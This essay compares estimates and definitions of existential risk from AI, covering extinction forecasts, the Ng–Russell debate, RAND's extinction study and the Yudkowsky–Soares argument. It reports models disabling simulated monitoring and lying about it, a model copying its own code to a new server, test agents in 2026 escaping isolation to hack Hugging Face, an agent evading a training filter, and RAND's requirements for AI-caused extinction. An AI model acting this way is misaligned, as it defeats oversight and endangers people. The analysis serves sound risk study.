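In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning prompted other researchers to publish numbers of their own. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them, which appear here with the results of two surveys:

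| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | None given | Median 10% |
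| Panel of 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Sorting the table by its last column would be misleading. Williams's figure assumes there is no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of either, and that either would eliminate the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%. Irving's 50% could be more or less alarming than Hubinger's figure, depending on whether he means within ten years or a thousand.

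The panel's estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts considered 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power, and assumed business as usual. Their period is the second shortest in the table, but their outcome is by far the mildest. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people, and a financial loss could qualify without any deaths. The estimates for the 18 risks also can't be added together, because a single disaster could fall under several of them.

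Even careful readers can mistake the period an estimate covers. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly says Hubinger's estimate covers "the next decade", but the summary above the article changes this to "this decade". The next decade runs to 2036, while the current one ends in about three years. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years means a risk of only about 3% by the end of 2029.

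The opposite mistake is to extend Hubinger's estimate to 2100 to compare it with the forecasts from 2023. His estimate covers only one decade, so we can't tell from it how much risk he expects later. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the total by 2100 would be more than half, but it would be much lower if, as he may think, the danger is concentrated in the next ten years.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before a talk on the subject, using a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' first question. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the survey of AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, and read a question about "unimpeded" AI progress, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to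 the wording.

### Are the numbers worth anything?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". If so, it is fair to ask why 10% is more reasonable than 1% or 40%.

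The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. Astronomers can work out the risk from an asteroid using well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory of what advanced AI will do. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and a good record of predicting elections or wars doesn't show that they can predict an event unlike anything that has happened before.

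Rosenberg and colleagues report that most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one well-known project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Forecasts for 2100 cover a period more than a hundred times as long, and nobody yet knows how much accuracy is lost.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially unreliable. One sceptic raised their estimate a hundredfold, from one in 100 million to one in a million, and said the last step had "frankly very little in the way of logic" behind it. The tournament also had few AI experts, so Grace and colleagues give a range of 0.49% to 10% around their median of 3%. That range accounts only for chance variation in who took part, not for the possibility that experts as a whole are wrong.

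There are some signs that both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the tournament, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025. This should lower our confidence in both groups' forecasts, especially the superforecasters', but it doesn't show that either group underestimated the risk of extinction.

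Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports a related complaint from Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and she compares claims that aren't with religious arguments.

Forecasts of extinction are hard to test, partly because nobody could check them after an extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, the first person's chance of being right only falls from 50% to about 47%, because both thought survival was likely. A forecast of 70% within three years is much easier to test. If we compared it with a 0.1% forecast in the same way, survival would cut its chance of being right from 50% to about 23%, provided there had been no regulation or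 slowdown that could explain the survival.

Participants and organisers in the adversarial collaboration suggested about 250 questions whose answers might bring the two sides together by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. So even good evidence about the next few years may leave most of the disagreement about 2100 unresolved.

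The most obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to act on some view of the risk anyway. An official who ignores AI because the numbers are unreliable is treating the risk as small, which is also a guess. The *Challenger* comparison in *Big Bang, Low Bar* supports this reply.

This reply is a good objection to an official who does nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. The disagreement is about expensive policies, such as a long halt to AI development, which might be justified at a risk of 20% but not at 0.12%. The choice of whether to adopt those policies depends most on the estimate, which is too unreliable to settle the question.

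Another reply is that policy often doesn't need a precise figure. One of the sceptics said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That seems right for precautions that require little sacrifice, but it is less convincing for policies that require a lot, since a danger 25 times as likely would normally justify giving up more.

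Numerical forecasts also help people find out where they disagree. The sceptics expected powerful AI this century and thought it could do serious damage later. Without separate forecasts for each period and outcome, readers could easily have concluded that the sceptics thought AI was harmless. The forecasts are useful for this purpose even if every figure is off by a factor of three.

These estimates are very weak measurements of the actual risk, but they are reasonably good records of what people believe, as long as the question is clear and is reported with the answer. Sometimes it isn't. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of an expert panel on AI, originally presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would *say* that progress had been rapid, and the institute corrected the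 wording after a reader complained.

### Rules that need a number

Suppose a definition counts something as an existential risk only if it has at least a 1% chance of causing catastrophe by 2100. AI would meet that threshold according to the estimates of the concerned group (20%) and the tournament experts (3%), but not those of the superforecasters (0.38%) or the sceptics (0.12%). Applying the definition therefore requires deciding whose estimate to use, which the two sides disagree about.

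A much lower threshold, such as one in a million, avoids most of this trouble because every median in these studies is well above it. But the sceptic whose estimate ended at exactly one in a million would still have moved AI across the threshold with a change that had little logic behind it. A threshold low enough for everyone to agree on also excludes very little, so the definition would be almost the same without it.

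The choice of outcome can also determine whether AI risk exceeds a threshold. The sceptics who gave a 0.12% probability of existential catastrophe gave 7.6% for a wider set of bad outcomes by the same date. Using the same sceptics' estimates, an agency with a 1% rule could reach either verdict depending on which outcome it asked about.

If a law or a company's safety policy needs a number, it should specify in advance the outcome, the end date, whether to assume new regulation, whose forecasts to use, and what to do when forecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred. Averaging the forecasts is a poor solution, because the mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which neither group believed and which depends almost entirely on the higher forecast. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1.5%. With a threshold of 5%, the choice of average would decide whether AI counted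 as an existential risk.

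## Is AI an existential risk under each definition?

In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), three of five experts answer no. A "no" could mean that AI could never cause an existential catastrophe, that it probably won't, or that it might in a few hundred years. A "yes" may apply only if somebody builds a machine far more intelligent than people. The main public positions on AI are easier to compare when their claims about probability, timing and certainty are explicit.

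### "Too far off"

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, explained in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* why he wasn't trying to stop AI from turning evil. He compared that work to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Mars may be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it today.

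Ng accepted that some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now". He was making a claim about timing and left the probability open. He based his practical conclusion on a further claim, that the danger was too distant for him to know how to work on it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in 2019 with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. He also thinks the comparison with Mars is false, because no one is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race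 to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells a story from Russell's book *Human Compatible* that makes a similar point. Aliens email humanity to warn that they will arrive in 30–50 years, and they get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

As with the asteroid due in 500 years, the important date is the last one on which humanity can start preparing. If preparing for the aliens takes forty years, that date falls between ten years ago and ten years from now, so humanity may already have missed it even though the aliens won't arrive for decades.

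The asteroid comparison answers Ng's point about timing better than his point about productivity. Astronomers who find an asteroid know what they have to deflect, but in 2015 nobody had anything close to a superintelligent machine to study. Not knowing how to start is a fair reason to wait, as long as somebody keeps checking whether that is still the case.

Other people have treated a prediction that superintelligence is far off as a denial of the risk. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts about when superintelligence would arrive, and many chose "more than 25 years". He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that these experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell object that thinking a catastrophe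 is more than 25 years away is no reason to ignore it.

### How far off is it now?

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) revived the Mars comparison in July 2025. The commentary accepts that developers will eventually have to deal with the danger, but concludes that there is "still plenty of time". Part of its case is a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Another part is the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.)

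That claim about agents is now out of date. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own assessment, it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents more independently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Agents can now do a technician's work, though they were poor independent researchers in that test. The survey result may still be right, because none of this shows that scaling alone is enough.

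Forecasts for advanced AI range from a few years to several decades:

- One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless people change course.
- In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system.
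- In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert estimate of 2050 and a median superforecaster estimate of 2047, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100 at all.

The experts put the chance of general AI arriving before 2100 at 80%, so their answers imply a probability of only about 40% by 2050. They also used a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Differing definitions of general AI therefore explain some of the gap between 2032 and 2050.

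If preparing for advanced AI takes fifteen years, the work should have begun in 2017 according to the Metaculus date, but could wait until 2035 according to the experts' date. Ng put the technology hundreds of years away, but none of these forecasts does. They also predict only when the technology will arrive, and a catastrophe might come much later or never.

### What current systems can do

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues review the evidence on "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require AI that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

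Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. One model copied to a new server what it had been told was its own code. But models lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control. They called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", and thought progress up to 2030 might slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

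This verdict rests on evidence published before December 2025, and the evidence on AI capabilities has changed quickly since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In January 2026, METR listed this length as about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can measure.

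Two later publications repeat the International AI Safety Report's February judgement that current AI capabilities are insufficient for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September, both cite the report for this claim, so they are not independent evidence for it. The report's judgement is based on evidence from 2025.

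### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

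In other cases, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, and the Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

These incidents are good evidence on two of the three conditions for loss of control, disposition and opportunity. The agents went beyond what anyone had authorised, and developers gave them the opportunity, sometimes by mistake. The incidents are weaker evidence on the third condition, capability. The agents did real damage, but people found out and stopped them, whereas after a loss of control there is no clear way to regain it. None of the agents had to keep itself running against people determined to switch it off.

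The incidents also weaken Ng's practical argument, because researchers now have misbehaving systems to study. But the incidents can't show how soon AI could defeat a serious attempt to contain it. Such incidents are likely whether or not people eventually learn to control AI, so they are stronger evidence that the problem has begun than that it will end in catastrophe.

### "Too unlikely"

Some sceptics argue from probability instead of timing. A 2023 essay in Noema calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence "an extremely unlikely scenario", partly because of the physical limits such a system would face. RAND, a policy research organisation, examined those limits in its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

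Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation did not qualify. They also set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

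| Method | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | All 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would escape infection | Could not rule extinction out |
| Heating the planet with very powerful greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to make a few hundred megatons of gas without being stopped | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would help |

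Killing everyone is very hard. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, the pathogen would have to kill more than 99.99995%. But the greenhouse gas scenario is a serious problem for the hypothesis, and the RAND team itself called it a "potential falsification", according to the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

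The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed;
4. the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

The danger is less remote than a list of four requirements suggests if the requirements tend to occur together. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. But an AI that can run a chemical industry is probably also good at deceiving people and maintaining machines. If the first requirement had a 10% chance, and each of the others had a 50% chance once the earlier ones were met, the chance of all four would be 1.25%, more than a hundred times higher. The RAND study gives no such probabilities, so it can't show which calculation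 is closer.

Critics object that the study counts only extinction. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about one in 8,000 of the country's people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could spend centuries on whatever it did next, and would no longer need to hide its chemical plants. The RAND team partly agrees, saying that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

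This is a strong criticism of anyone who treats the study as an assessment of existential risk. On Ord's definition, a permanent takeover is already an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives it. The criticism is weaker if the study is read as an answer to the narrower question the team asked. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans across a wide range of environments, but he adds that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be insufficient. Unlike a volcano, a capable AI might anticipate how people will respond.

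Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone, and he supports AI safety research. He opposes shutting down AI development because that would give up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He may be right, but his study can't support that position, because weighing the benefits against a catastrophe requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and he deliberately left that out.

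### "Nearly certain if built"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The title is a claim of conditional certainty. It gives no date and leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine.

If we ignore catastrophes caused by weaker AI, the overall probability is:

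P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe|built)

If the second factor is 99%, a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence makes the overall probability about 50%, and a treaty that cuts that chance to 10% makes it about 10%. A person who accepts the book's whole argument could therefore give the same overall figure as the median AI researcher. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the odds of doom at 99.99%, which on this formula requires near-certainty about both factors.

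Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from their institute, describes several possible futures. In one, called "Off Switch and Halt", countries develop the means to restrict dangerous AI work and then stop it together. People who thought extinction was certain whatever anyone did would have no reason to plan for this.

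The argument for the second factor goes roughly as follows. Developers train an AI rather than writing its goals line by line, so its goals may differ from the ones they wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A much more capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal otherwise. (Russell makes the same argument about switching AI off.) If the system was also much better than people at planning and inventing, it would succeed. People would die because they were in its way or it used up what they needed to live.

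Many critics think the argument overlooks the period in which AI improves step by step, when developers can find and correct bad goals in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Some of the experts whose views Bengio and colleagues summarise also expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on an AI too weak to take over has not been tested on one that could. The first real test would be on a system able to kill everyone, and if the method failed, there would be no second attempt. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence for this worry, finding that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that penalising bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI's week-long delay in July is another reason to be less confident in monitoring.

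But having only one attempt does not make failure nearly certain. The first crewed Moon landing succeeded after rehearsals that had stopped short of landing. Its engineers had well-tested physics and no opponent. AI developers may have neither advantage, so their chance of success could be much lower. It could still be 50% or 1%, and we can't tell which from the fact that they have only one attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that building superintelligence now would be extremely dangerous, but they have not shown that the probability of failure is close to one.

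### The verdicts

A fourth view is that people will lose control gradually, as AI takes over work and decisions. The same person can hold more than one of these views. The researcher quoted by Imagining the Digital Future, for example, thinks that complete disempowerment and extinction are more likely than not, and could come either quickly or slowly.

To compare the definitions, the four views need definite figures. These are only illustrations:

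- **Unlikely but possible:** a 0.1% chance of extinction this century and none later.
- **Probable but distant:** a 50% chance of extinction, all of it after 2200.
- **Near-certain if built:** a 99% chance of extinction soon after anyone builds superintelligence, and an even chance that somebody builds it by 2060.
- **Gradual:** a 10% chance that people permanently lose control, with a point of no return in 2080 and the worst harm after 2150.

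In the table, the probability definition uses a threshold of 1% over all future time. The time-horizon definition covers the next hundred years and sets no minimum probability. Under the expected-value definition, anything with some chance of causing a loss of at least 50% counts as a risk.

| View of AI | Outcome-only | Probability threshold | Time horizon | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
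| Unlikely but possible | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probable but distant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless later years count for less |
| Near-certain if built | Yes | Yes, for now | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual | Yes, if losing control is enough | Yes, if judged as a whole | Depends how it is dated | Yes, but over decades |

AI could be a serious concern even with a "no" in the first row, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. AI counts as an existential risk under the expected-value definition because extinction, even if unlikely, would destroy nearly all of the future's expected value.

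In the second row, the catastrophe meets the probability threshold but falls outside the time horizon. A rule that combined the two, such as "at least a 1% chance within a hundred years", would exclude it. The expected-value definition would also exclude it for anyone who discounts later years at 3% a year, because extinction after 2200 would then remove less than 1% of the future's value. Ng's view is close to this row, except that he never said the catastrophe was probable.

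The words "for now" in the third row matter most for policy. The overall probability is 49.5%, far above the threshold. Suppose a treaty cuts the chance of anyone building superintelligence to 0.5%. The overall probability would then also be about 0.5%, and AI would no longer be an existential risk under this definition. A government could cite that result as a reason to leave the treaty, even though superintelligence would be as deadly as before.

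Under the expected-value definition, the existential catastrophe in the third row can happen when somebody builds the machine, before anyone dies. If a future without superintelligence is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, expected value falls from 50.5 to 1 at that moment, a loss of 98%. For a pessimist who was already almost certain that somebody would build it, the drop would be much smaller, because the expected value would already be low. The deaths would then remove the remaining value, so AI would still be an existential risk under this definition.

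The last row has the most conditions. The American Act, which is limited to extinction, would not cover a loss of control that people survived. An agency with a 1% threshold might miss the danger if it assessed unemployment, propaganda and government dependence on AI separately. The hundred-year horizon includes the point of no return in 2080 but not the worst of the harm, which comes after 2150. Under the expected-value definition, the loss may be large enough to qualify only when it is added up over several decades.

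### What a definition can settle

We can find out whether two people disagree about AI or about the term "existential risk" by asking both to list the possible futures, with a date and a probability for each. If their lists match but only one of them calls AI an existential risk, they disagree about the term, and a shared definition would resolve the disagreement.

Several of the disputes above are at least partly of this kind. The RAND team and its critics could agree about everything an AI might do after a takeover and still disagree about whether the takeover itself counts. Etzioni and Dafoe could agree that superintelligence is more than 25 years away. Two people could accept that extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and that a treaty will probably stop anyone from building it. One of them might still call superintelligence a grave existential risk while the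 other says the risk is low.

A definition can't settle other disagreements, such as whether general AI will arrive in 2032 or 2050, how long it takes to prepare, or whether the four abilities on RAND's list tend to appear together. Ng and Russell disagree mainly about such questions, since both accept that AI could be dangerous one day. Evidence can help answer them, and some is already available. It is no longer reasonable to doubt, as it was in 2025, that agents can do a technician's work in AI research.

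A few disputes are about values, so neither definitions nor evidence would settle them. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how much benefit from AI would justify a 1% chance of extinction, or whether a comfortable life without any influence would be a catastrophe.

The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is almost entirely about facts, and it is the hardest to resolve safely because the only direct test is to build a superintelligence. Experiments on weaker systems can make one side more or less plausible, but the two sides disagree about whether those results would hold for a superintelligence.
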